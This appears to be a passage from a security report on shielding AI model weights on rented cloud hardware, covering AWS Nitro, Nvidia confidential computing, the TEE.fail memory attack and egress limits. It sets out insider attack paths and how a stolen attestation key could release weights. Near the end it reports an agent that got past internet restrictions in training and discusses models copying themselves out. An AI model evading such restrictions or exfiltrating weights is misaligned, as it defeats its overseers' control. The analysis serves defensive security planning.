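AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that Nitro divides a server into two parts. The customer's programs run on the main board, which has the ordinary processors and their memory. Everything that connects the server to the outside world, including networking and storage, runs on Nitro Cards, which are small separate computers with Amazon-designed chips. The cards encrypt the data that passes through them, and the encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' own memory. AWS says that neither its operators nor the customer's software can get the keys from there.

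One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the server and checks it each time it starts:

1. The controller starts from code built permanently into its chip, then verifies the rest of its own firmware. If anything has changed, the rest of the system's data stays encrypted and the server goes out of service.
2. A Nitro Security Chip on the main board prevents the main processors and the BMC from starting.
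3. The controller checks their firmware. If it is unaltered, the controller tells the security chip to let them start.
4. If the customer is renting virtual machines, the controller loads a signed copy of the Nitro Hypervisor onto the main board. A bare-metal server skips this step.

These checks should defeat the attack described earlier, in which someone with a BMC password installs altered startup firmware to steal an encryption key. The security chip controls writes to the firmware while the server is running, and the controller would detect any change at the next restart. On bare-metal servers, the chip also prevents the customer's programs from changing the firmware, which protects the next customer.

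Amazon built the hypervisor without networking software, a general file system or a command line, which are most of what an intruder would want. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components never open a connection to the outside during normal operation. They wait for a command, carry it out and return the result.

Amazon's staff manage servers through a fixed set of commands, called administrative APIs, such as those that start or stop a virtual machine. AWS says that Nitro checks and logs every use of these APIs, that none of them can return customer data, and that even its most privileged operators cannot bypass them.

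### What the independent review covered

In late 2022, Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine these claims. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of NCC's report, assessed seven of them:

- Amazon's employees cannot log in to the host.
- The administrative APIs cannot reach customer content.
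- Employees cannot read content in a server's local storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
- Employees cannot read encrypted network traffic.
- Every use of the APIs requires authorization.
- Nitro logs every use of them.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software, which employees cannot install directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's design fully supports all seven claims, and they found no other way into the servers. An administrator receives a digital token that works only for particular machines and soon expires. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. They compared the damage from a malicious administrator to that from a minor hardware failure, so an administrator might interrupt Anthropic's work but should not be able to read its weights.

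The review was much narrower than these conclusions may suggest. Redford and Kuan interviewed Nitro's senior engineers, including the lead developer, and read internal design documents. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how Amazon had built any component. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware and software, and the physical security of the data centers. Redford and Kuan did not guarantee that Amazon's information was correct or that the real system matched the design.

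Liguori, an Amazon vice president, wrote in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC had "affirmed our claims". That is accurate only for the design as it stood in early 2023. Amazon made Trainium2 generally available in December 2024, so the review can't have covered Rainier's servers specifically.

### What Amazon promises in its contracts

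Amazon has also put its limits on operator access into the AWS Service Terms, its standard contract. In the presentation *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026), another Amazon vice president, stressed that this makes the limits legally binding. If an employee did read a customer's data, the customer could have a legal claim.

In the May 2026 edition of the AWS terms, Amazon also promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data tied to the customer's account, to compete with that customer's products. This matters to Anthropic because Amazon could use such material to develop its own models. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon's researchers released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, in December 2026.

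The standard terms have exceptions. Amazon may use information about how customers use its services to improve those services. Labels, file identifiers and access rules do not count as customer content, so a checkpoint's name could have less protection than the checkpoint itself. Amazon may also remove content or block access to it without prior notice if a government orders or requests this, though that clause does not mention handing over a copy.

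Anthropic has probably negotiated its own contract, given the size of its purchases, and those terms could be stricter.

### Does the protection extend to Trainium?

In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), Amazon says that none of its employees can access the data customers send to its accelerators, including Trainium. Wilson makes a similar claim about "AI accelerators" in general, but his slides do not explain how Amazon enforces it inside the chip.

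Amazon's use of "confidential computing" can be misleading. For Nvidia's chips, the term refers to a trusted execution environment with an encrypted link to the host. AWS defines it more broadly, as using specialized hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing. A server could meet that definition without encrypting accelerator memory or the links between chips.

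In the table below, "not established" means neither AWS's guide to Nitro's components nor Wilson's slides answer the question for Trainium. Amazon's technical manuals for the chips may answer it.

| Protection | Nitro servers in general | Trainium servers |
|---|---|---|
| No login for Amazon's staff | Claimed by Amazon; NCC found that the design supports it | Claimed by Amazon |
| Encrypted accelerator memory | Not part of the general design | Not established |
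| Encrypted links between accelerators | Not part of the general design | Not established for NeuronLink |
| Encrypted traffic between servers | Yes, if both have recent Nitro Cards | *Probably for ordinary traffic*; not established for training traffic over EFA |
| Encrypted lines between data centers | Yes, on Amazon's own network | *Probably the same* |
| Remote attestation | Available through Nitro Enclaves, isolated areas within a server that Amazon launched in 2020; for whole EC2 servers since 2025 | Not established |
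| Keys released only after attestation | Available at least through Nitro Enclaves | Not established |
| Virtual machines or bare metal | Nitro supports both | Not established which Anthropic uses |

The lack of memory and link encryption would matter mainly against people with physical access. If Nitro works as described, a remote administrator has no command for reading the accelerator's memory, even if that memory is unencrypted. Someone who can attach equipment to the hardware could read unencrypted data without such a command.

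Attestation would help Anthropic guard against its own staff as well as Amazon's. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how a customer can build a fixed software image that its own administrators cannot enter. A server can then prove that it started with this image before it receives a key. If Trainium servers support this, Anthropic could keep its engineers from getting the root access that Lambda's customers have. The proof could show that Anthropic's software was unaltered, but it would depend on hardware that Amazon designed, so Anthropic would still have to trust Amazon about the layers underneath.

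Amazon describes Rainier as an EC2 cluster and EC2 as a way to rent "virtual computers". This is weak evidence that Rainier uses virtual machines, because EC2 also rents out bare-metal servers. The difference affects how much of Amazon's software runs on the servers holding the weights. A hypervisor controls the memory of its virtual machines, so altered hypervisor code could read any weights in that memory. Bare-metal servers don't run Amazon's hypervisor, but they still contain Nitro Cards.

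### A support engineer

When a Trainium server starts giving wrong results, an Amazon support engineer can use the administrative APIs to investigate or restart it, but cannot open a command line on the host and look through its memory. If the engineer tries an unauthorized command, Nitro blocks it and logs the attempt.

Amazon accepts that this makes some faults harder to fix. In rare cases, its engineers cannot find the cause on the customer's server and have to reproduce the problem, at the customer's request, on separate debugging hardware. Engineers can look inside this hardware, so Anthropic should reproduce the fault with meaningless numbers in place of its real weights.

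Nitro also does not control every service a customer may run on it. For example, Amazon offers a managed version of the job scheduler Kubernetes. Someone who could submit a job to Anthropic's cluster might be able to run a program on a host that holds the weights without logging in to it. AWS says it also designed this service without operator access, and NCC reviewed it separately. Customers can also turn on logs that show anything Amazon's staff do through the cluster's control interface. It is unclear whether Anthropic uses the managed Kubernetes service on Rainier.

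Engineers on Amazon's Bedrock team may be better placed to reach the weights. Bedrock is Amazon's own service for AI models, and more than 100,000 customers run Claude through it. Nitro protects a server's customer from its operator, but if the Bedrock team is the customer of the servers it uses, Nitro would not stop that team from logging in to them. This is an inference from how Nitro works. Amazon may have other rules that prevent such logins, and Bedrock may not use Rainier's chips at all.

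### A developer who can change Nitro's code

A developer who can add commands could add one that reads customer data, even if none exists now. Amazon can update the hypervisor and the software on Nitro Cards while customers' programs keep running, with almost no noticeable effect. This lets it fix security flaws quickly on thousands of servers, but a malicious update would spread the same way.

Altered hypervisor code could read a virtual machine's memory. Altered card software could copy the storage and network keys, or read files as they pass through. Anthropic can keep checkpoints from being read this way by encrypting them before they reach the card. But the cards also carry all the server's traffic, so altered card software might bypass any firewall Anthropic runs on the server and send stolen data out. A limit on outbound data elsewhere on the network could still stop a large transfer.

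To get this far, the developer would need Amazon to approve, test and sign her code. Redford and Kuan found that this process gives a malicious developer no opportunity to introduce an unauthorized function. Their finding is encouraging but untested, because they examined the process on paper and not the code it produces. A developer could also disguise a back door as an ordinary programming mistake, which reviewers might miss.

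Mathematical proof makes that harder in some parts of Nitro. In 2026, Amazon introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines separate. Wilson says Amazon has written 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that the engine works correctly and allows no unauthorized flow of information between virtual machines. Amazon has also proved that the part of the Nitro Controller that reads incoming commands is free of memory-safety errors, a common source of break-ins.

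If a developer added a leak to proven code, the proof should fail. To get the leak past the proof, she would have to change the property Amazon was proving or hide the leak in software that has no proof. Wilson's slides do not show whether Rainier uses the Isolation Engine. On a cluster reserved for Anthropic, separating virtual machines from each other also matters less than separating them from Amazon's own software.

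Attestation might not reveal a bad update to Anthropic. Amazon presents attestation as a way to check the software a customer runs on a server, and the update would be in the layers below that software.

### A technician in the data center

Amazon lets employees and contractors into its data centers only if they have a business reason to be there, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. They must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the server floor. Amazon logs its employees' visits and revokes their access when they no longer need it. It also keeps storage devices under its control until it has securely wiped or destroyed them.

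A technician who steals a drive should get only encrypted data. Stealing the whole server would not help much, because the unencrypted storage keys are in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

The weights are easier to reach while the server is running. The technician could try to attach a probe to a Trainium2 chip or intercept data on the NeuronLink cables, which connect servers within an UltraServer. Some training methods send pieces of the weights between chips, so a tap could capture them if the link is unencrypted. Researchers have published physical attacks on protected memory in other chips. Wilson says the Nitro Security Chip protects against "physical attacks", but his slides do not specify which ones, and NCC excluded such attacks from its review.

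One probe would still capture only part of the model. If Anthropic spread the 2 terabytes of weights from the earlier example evenly over the 64 chips of one UltraServer, each chip would hold about 31 gigabytes. Anthropic has not said how it divides its models, but the technician would probably have to tap many chips, or one connection for a long time, without getting caught by a colleague or on camera. This would require far more skill than replacing a broken part, so a state-backed spy is a more plausible culprit than an ordinary thief.

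Xie and colleagues report that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 chips in 2027 to companies that will run them outside AWS. Independent researchers could then look for weaknesses and publish them, but an intelligence service could also buy the chips and practice attacking them.

### An executive with authority over all three

The safeguards against a dishonest developer or technician depend on the rest of Amazon wanting to stop them. An executive could not get the weights by ordering the support engineer to read them, because the engineer has no command for doing so. But she could order developers to write one and reviewers to approve it, and Nitro would accept the update because it had a valid signature. She could also send a technician into the data center with an official reason to be there and have someone else ignore the logs.

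Few people at Amazon have that much authority. Xie and colleagues report that since December 2025, Annapurna Labs, the Amazon group that designs Trainium and the Nitro hardware, has been part of an organization that reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rather than to Matt Garman, who runs AWS. According to AWS's guide to Nitro, AWS teams write the cards' firmware, so Garman may be able to order a software change without Annapurna. An order that also involved chip design would probably have to come from Jassy or someone acting for him.

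Redford and Kuan argue that Amazon has no reason to let its staff read customers' data and that doing so would go against its business interests. This argument is persuasive for most customers but weaker for Anthropic, whose weights could be worth a great deal to Amazon's own researchers. However, Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and many other customers might leave if they learned that it had used Nitro to copy someone's data. An executive who wanted the weights would also need help from people who could refuse or tell the press. A secret government demand might be harder to refuse. There is no public evidence that anyone at Amazon has tried to take Anthropic's weights. Critics and Anthropic disagree over whether Anthropic's security policy covers Amazon's executives.

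Anthropic could ask Amazon for accelerators that block the host from reading their memory, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend. It is unusually well placed to do so, because Amazon says that Anthropic's engineers communicate with Annapurna almost daily and help shape the design of future Trainium chips. With such accelerators, an executive could no longer get the weights by changing Nitro alone, but she might be able to order Annapurna to sign new accelerator firmware as well.

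## Can the chips protect weights from whoever holds the hardware?

Current chips can do a lot to protect weights from someone who has taken over a server's software, but they are much less reliable against someone who can open the server. In 2025, academics used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys that servers use to prove they are secure. The weak point was the main processor, not the accelerator, but today's best-documented accelerators depend on that processor.

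### Running a model on a machine the lab doesn't trust

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how a lab could run a model on rented machines without letting the operator read it. The lab owns the weights, the user owns the questions and answers, and the operator owns the machines. The design does not require these three parties to trust each other.

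The lab first encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. When a server needs the model, the following happens:

1. The operator starts a small loading program inside a trusted execution environment. The program contains no secrets, so the operator may read its code.
2. The program copies in the encrypted weights, which it cannot read yet.
3. The hardware measures the software in the protected area and signs the result. The program sends this proof to a key service, along with a temporary public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the program can decrypt it.
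4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the version the lab approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering questions.

The operator's software carries all these messages. It can block them, which would stop the service, but it should have access only to encrypted data. Some companies already sell services based on similar technology. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI developer Cohere describes one in which the company runs models inside protected virtual machines and uses an Intel service to check the hardware's proof.

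### Who holds the key?

The easiest place to keep the decryption key is the operator's own key service, which may already be able to check proofs from the operator's machines. But this leaves the key with the operator, who could bypass the access rules and use the service to decrypt the weights. A hacker who stole the lab's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rules.

A lab can instead run the key service on its own machine. This keeps the key away from the operator, but the lab has to build the service securely and check every proof correctly. If it checked signatures incorrectly, an attacker could substitute a malicious loading program and receive the key.

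The third option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is hard on some current systems because their protected areas have no permanent storage, so the key would be lost when the program stopped.

One proposal for especially risky models is to keep the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. An attacker would then have fewer chances to request the key. This would work best for a model that stays loaded for weeks, although a large cluster has to restart some servers every day.

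### What the design takes for granted

The hardware signs its proof with a secret key, and the design fails if someone copies that key. The lab also has to trust the loading program, because a valid proof shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the lab and the operator to inspect the source code. Each can then build the program independently and compare results, because a company that built it alone could add a hidden function.

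If the lab fixes a flaw in the loading program but forgets to withdraw its approval of the old version, an attacker can start the old version, pass the check and exploit the flaw.

The design covers only inference, so it does not protect weights during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for models at SL4 or above, a lab may want to keep the weights from everyone, including its own staff, from the start of training. The lab could train inside a trusted execution environment, or harden the training servers as much as possible and destroy every readable copy of the weights afterwards. They do not work out either option in detail. They also leave out the links between accelerators, although the largest models have to be split across many chips.

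### What Nvidia's chips offer

Nvidia's GPUs use two protected areas, one on the main processor and one on the GPU. The main processor holds the unencrypted weights in its protected area and encrypts them before sending them over PCIe to the GPU, which decrypts them. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the main processor must support either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Both isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server and encrypt its memory.

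The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips. "Not established" means neither Nvidia's product page for Rubin nor the press report cited below settles the question.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in GPU memory | Readable to the GPU, blocked from the host | Same | Not established |
| Link to the main processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to the announcement |
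| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to the announcement |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Depends on the main processor's protection | Yes | Yes | Not established |

Nvidia left out encryption between GPUs in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance, so anyone who tapped those links could read whatever the GPUs sent each other. Blackwell encrypts those links. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

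Even a 72-GPU rack is a small part of a training cluster. Data sent between racks would need separate encryption, and the lab would have to find out who provides that encryption and who holds the keys.

Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that in confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the BMC, the server's remote-management processor, from accessing customer data and give it only basic information about the card's health. This should stop someone with a BMC password from reading GPU memory directly. The loading program's proof should also reveal altered startup firmware, provided the main processor measures that firmware correctly.

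### Google's TPUs and other accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Google's protected virtual machines among existing confidential computing services, but that does not show whether the protection covers Google's TPUs. The only accelerator they name as having built-in support for confidential computing is Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback for accelerators without built-in protection. The server's hardware can attach the accelerator to the main processor's protected area so that no other software can reach the accelerator. But data still travels to it unencrypted, and they warn that the method is not airtight. If TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips lack built-in protection, a lab that rents them would have to accept this weaker method or rely on the operator's own restrictions, such as Nitro.

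### How well does the protection work against software?

Nvidia keeps much of its design secret, so researchers have had to reconstruct it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) tested a single H100 with the access a hostile host would have. The results are mostly reassuring about the weights but less so about the rest of the system.

The researchers first tried to read the GPU's control settings from the host, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned real values. Nvidia does not document what most of these settings do, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving them visible was dangerous.

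Researchers also examined the messages between the main processor and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the contents of its control commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. A hostile host could use this information to follow the GPU's activity, and could also reorder, repeat or drop commands. Large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, which could reveal roughly how much data was moving.

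Gu and colleagues disclosed these leaks to Nvidia and do not report recovering any weights through them. But they could not determine whether one important path was secure, because Nvidia does not publish the code for it. They also warn that an attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine on the main processor defeats the GPU's protection too, since that machine holds the data before the GPU receives it.

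### What it costs in performance

Nvidia now puts the cost for inference at a few percent. For Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company ran a model with 397 billion parameters on its HGX B300 server, which uses a newer version of Blackwell. It advertises 98 percent of normal performance. Its own results range from 92.5 to 99 percent, depending on the work:

| Length of each request | Loss of output per GPU |
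|---|---|
| About 1,000 word fragments in, 1,000 out | 2.0 to 7.5 percent |
| About 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 1.0 to 3.6 percent |

Most of the delay comes from securely sending each new piece of work to the GPU. Longer inputs give the GPU more to do each time, which probably explains why their slowdown is smaller. These losses are smaller than the 10 to 20 percent that Jain and colleagues gave as the reason most inference runs without confidential computing. However, Nvidia was testing its own product and chose the model and the software. For Rubin, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-native performance".

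Neither Nvidia's B300 test nor an earlier benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), measures a large training run. The protections would probably slow training more, because thousands of servers have to exchange updates constantly, while a copy of a model that answers questions may fit on one server. Network cards usually cannot read protected memory, so the main processor has to encrypt outgoing data and copy it to a shared area first. If training updates had to be copied this way, the network could become a bottleneck. This is an inference from how protected virtual machines work, and newer hardware may avoid the extra copying.

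Even a small percentage loss is expensive for a lab. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a 5 percent loss is equivalent to switching off 5,000 of them.

### Breaking the protection with cheap equipment

A main processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. TDX and SEV encrypt this data because anyone who opens the server can reach the modules.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on that encryption. According to SecurityWeek, it uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the team built the device from off-the-shelf parts. TEE.fail was the first such attack on DDR5, the type of memory in recent servers, and came a few weeks after two other attacks.

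The team broke three vendors' protections:

- **Intel:** They extracted secret keys from virtual machines protected by TDX.
- **AMD:** They did the same with SEV-SNP, the stronger version of SEV, even with a newer defense called Ciphertext Hiding turned on.
- **Nvidia:** They used stolen attestation keys to defeat its GPU confidential computing, so that an AI program could run without any of the promised protection.

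Some of the keys they took were attestation keys, which sign the hardware's proof of its own state. They got these from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy, so installing the latest firmware would not have helped. Firmware updates do fix many of the software flaws that other researchers have found in TDX and SEV-SNP, though.

SC Media attributes the weakness to both companies' use of deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted. An observer can learn from these repetitions without knowing the key. Nvidia avoids this problem on the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that its GPUs vary the encryption with every message because identical encrypted messages could help an attacker.

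### What a stolen attestation key could do to a lab

A forged proof could give an attacker the whole model. Suppose a lab uses the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and the operator's technician obtains the attestation key of one server. The technician could use it to make an unprotected machine appear to be running the approved loading program. The key service would accept the signature and send the key that decrypts the weights. If the technician could also reach the cloud storage, they could decrypt all 2 terabytes of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example.

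This is an inference from the published results, not a report of an actual theft. If it is correct, the attack is more serious than putting a probe on one accelerator, which would yield only a fragment of the model. The technician could also remove the recording device after getting the attestation key.

A dedicated cluster gives the lab some ways to limit the damage. If the proof identifies the individual machine, the lab could keep a list of the cluster's servers and refuse requests from any others. An attacker then could not use a key taken from a server bought secondhand. The lab could also investigate any request for the weights made when no server was due to restart. Neither measure would reliably stop an operator who took the key from a listed server and waited for a real restart.

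Access to the server is a bigger obstacle than the price of the equipment. An ordinary technician would have to install the device without colleagues seeing it or cameras recording it, although replacing faulty memory would be a good excuse for opening the server. The company that runs the data center could authorize the work itself. Guards, escorts and searches therefore remain necessary even if the lab encrypts everything, and they have to be effective against the operator's own managers.

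### Did the vendors promise to stop this?

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also published an advisory, and SC Media reports that Intel does not plan a fix either.

Nvidia's position is harder to reconcile with the results. In August 2025, two months before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among the goals of Nvidia's confidential computing. Their example was devices placed on PCIe links or DDR memory, the kind the researchers used. They excluded only "sophisticated" physical attacks and attempts to shut a system down.

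Nvidia's GPUs encrypt the PCIe link, but Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect the main processor's memory. AMD says its product is not meant to resist physical attacks. A lab that read only Nvidia's document could reasonably think it was protected against TEE.fail.

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) states that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This is too broad for Nvidia, whose white paper includes basic physical attacks in its threat model, but it is close to correct as a guide to what a lab can rely on.

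The difference matters most when the machine's owner is the potential thief. In a reference design for AI models that customers run in their own data centers, Nvidia says that the model's developer keeps "exclusive control of model weights". But the customer can open the servers unobserved at any time. After TEE.fail, Nvidia's claim is hard to accept where the servers use the Intel and AMD processors whose protections the researchers broke, unless something else prevents the customer from tampering. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own main processor, so the TEE.fail results do not automatically apply to it, but they do not show that it is safe either.

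### Accelerators that don't need the main processor

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to block the host from their memory without relying on the main processor. TEE.fail strengthens the case for this. If the key service sent the key straight to the accelerator, the main processor would only pass along encrypted data, so someone recording the server's memory couldn't read it. An attestation key stolen from the main processor would also be useless, because the lab would check the accelerator's attestation instead.

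Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this arrangement among their options. It would also remove the need for a second protected area on the main processor. Nvidia's GPUs already have some of the necessary parts. Each has its own identity key, which Nvidia builds in during manufacturing, and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell depends on the main processor to isolate the GPU's memory and to verify the code that runs on it.

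The draft would also require the accelerator to store its keys in a separate secure component that the host can't reach. Accelerators would check each other's identity directly before exchanging data. Encrypting the links between them would not be enough, because the host could still read any data that passed through it unencrypted.

#### Detecting tampering

Without the main processor as a target, a physical attacker would have to attack the accelerator itself. This is already difficult. Gu and colleagues note that opening the chip's package to probe its high-bandwidth memory is likely to destroy the hardware. But a state could afford to ruin many chips while learning how to do it.

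Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection to cover every part of the accelerator where data is readable, including the circuits that do the computing. Protecting only the component that stores the keys would leave the weights exposed. But they let each lab choose the methods based on its own risk assessment, so the draft does not yet give chip makers a clear test to pass.

They also call for physical inspections, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests, before a lab first uses critical hardware and periodically afterwards. Inspecting every accelerator in a cluster of several hundred thousand would be a huge job, so a lab would probably have to test samples and could miss a few altered chips.

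#### Running only signed code

If the accelerator runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the host cannot load a program to copy out the weights. The attacker could still use the composition attack described earlier, in which the host calls approved operations in a harmful order.

Gu and colleagues found a related weakness in the H100: a hostile host can reorder some control commands. They did not show that reordering could be used to steal data, and control commands are different from the calculations a model performs. But the finding is evidence that encrypting each command does not guarantee that the GPU receives the commands in the right order.

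Checking the order of operations in the accelerator's firmware requires the chip maker's cooperation. Thiergart and colleagues say labs could instead combine operations into larger, verified ones without that help, although this might complicate the labs' software. On Blackwell, the lab would still depend on the main processor to verify the code, so combining operations would not solve the problem that TEE.fail exposed.

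It is unclear whether either method is practical beyond inference. A finished model performs much the same operations for every request, so a lab can check them in advance. Researchers who train models or study their internals change their code often and would need each new version verified and signed. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

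## Can weights be kept from leaving a cluster that spans several sites?

A lab can make theft of weights over a network very slow if its cluster has little other data to send out. This is realistic when only the lab's own staff use the model, but much harder when the cluster serves customers or trains a model jointly with another site, because both need fast connections that a thief could also use.

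### How long would a theft take?

The calculations in this section are illustrative and do not describe any lab's real limits. Storing each parameter of the earlier trillion-parameter model in one byte instead of two, a compression that suits inference, reduces the weights to 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them out of the cluster takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which a single modern network port can reach, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second, which is slower than most home internet connections.

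| Speed of the transfer | Weights at one byte per parameter (1 TB) | Weights at two bytes (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 160 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 19 days | 130 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 185 days | 3.5 years |

A thief who only wants to run the model would take the smallest file. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the transfer time again but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

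The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, does not set a specific speed limit. Each lab has to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The attacker considered in the standard can spend years on one operation, so a 93-day transfer would not deter it. A lab that cannot otherwise detect the theft might have to lower the limit to 0.1 megabits per second. Transferring 1 terabyte would then take two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. If the lab could reliably detect the transfer within a day, it would lose at most about a ninth of the weights at a limit of 10 megabits per second.

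Detection therefore matters as much as the limit. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to track how much data leaves, compare traffic with its normal pattern and look for steganography, which is data hidden inside innocent-looking messages. They also keep NIST's requirement for regular exfiltration tests. A lab could run one by trying to send out a dummy file the size of its model.

A strict limit on outgoing data interferes little with internal use. Language models read and write in tokens, which are word fragments that take up about four bytes each as text. A limit of one megabit per second therefore allows about 31,000 tokens a second, or 2.7 billion a day, which should be plenty for researchers who read a model's answers and run its code elsewhere.

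### Customers use the same exit

Now suppose the cluster serves the public and generates a million tokens a second. At four bytes each, the answers alone require 32 megabits per second. Limiting outbound traffic to that rate would still let the 1-terabyte file out in about three days.

Customers use some of that capacity, so a thief could not use all of it. But the lab has to set the limit for its busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at other times. If traffic fell by half for twelve hours a day, a thief who used only the spare capacity would need about twelve days.

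Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave. This works for research tools but not for serving customers, who remain outside the enclave.

A thief who controlled the software that sends the answers could also replace some of them with pieces of the weights, keeping the total volume normal. To catch this, the lab would have to check the answers themselves. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported building a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production service came from a specific set of weights. Its stated aim is to protect the integrity of its models' output, but the check could plausibly also expose stolen data disguised as answers, because the model would not have generated that data. Anthropic has not published how much hidden data the prototype would miss. It also began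 signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless glitch.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access, so outbound controls also have to work against the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat. Their first version has no controls specifically for this, although they expect the defenses against states to provide much of the needed protection. A hardware limit should help against both human attackers and models, because it caps the flow of data regardless of the sender.

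### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic has published more about egress limits than the other labs covered here. In May 2025, it announced "preliminary" egress limits as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections introduced with Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the egress limits as more experimental than most of the other ASL-3 measures, which followed established practice. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to prevent theft, even by an attacker who had taken over much of its other infrastructure, but did not claim that they were already that low. Work on the limits had already forced staff to find out what data was leaving their systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to detect.

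By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the word "preliminary", but it still claimed only modestly, in that month's risk report, that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. That phrase implies weights of at least 2 terabytes, so the one-byte example above may make theft look faster than it would be.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, again lists egress limits among ten main controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so the egress limits could have exceptions that outsiders don't know about. None of these accounts gives the speed limit, which is understandable because a thief who knew it could stay just below it.

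Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are also not designed for the attackers in the SL5 Standard. Their scope excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic described the limits in 2025 as a step toward keeping its weights on isolated networks, if that ever became necessary. In May 2026 it was skeptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, but it had not focused on physical security to match. It plans to run inference in isolated environments soon, though it is unclear whether these systems will serve customers. If they do, Anthropic will have to choose a limit for the connection that carries the answers out.

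### Who sets the limit on a rented cluster?

In Lambda's published bare-metal cluster design, the lab controls the outer firewall and can set the limit there. On Amazon's servers, Nitro Cards carry all the traffic, so Amazon's equipment might have to enforce any limit that Anthropic asked for or configured. In that case, Amazon's staff could raise the limit or ignore an alarm.

Anthropic has not disclosed where its egress limits are on its partners' clusters or who monitors them. In its 2025 report, it requires outside partners to have equivalent security controls. It lists nine such controls, which include audit logging and protection against insiders but not egress limits, although the list is not exhaustive.

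A limit at the edge of the cluster also does not prevent copying within the cloud company's network. Someone could copy the weights from Anthropic's storage to another customer's account in the same cloud, perhaps without the data crossing the limited connection. Anthropic tries to prevent this with rules that block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It enforces these rules with the cloud's built-in policy tools, so it depends on the provider much as OpenAI depends on Azure. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* describes a related danger, in which someone with enough control over a provider's data center redirects traffic meant for a new server to a different machine.

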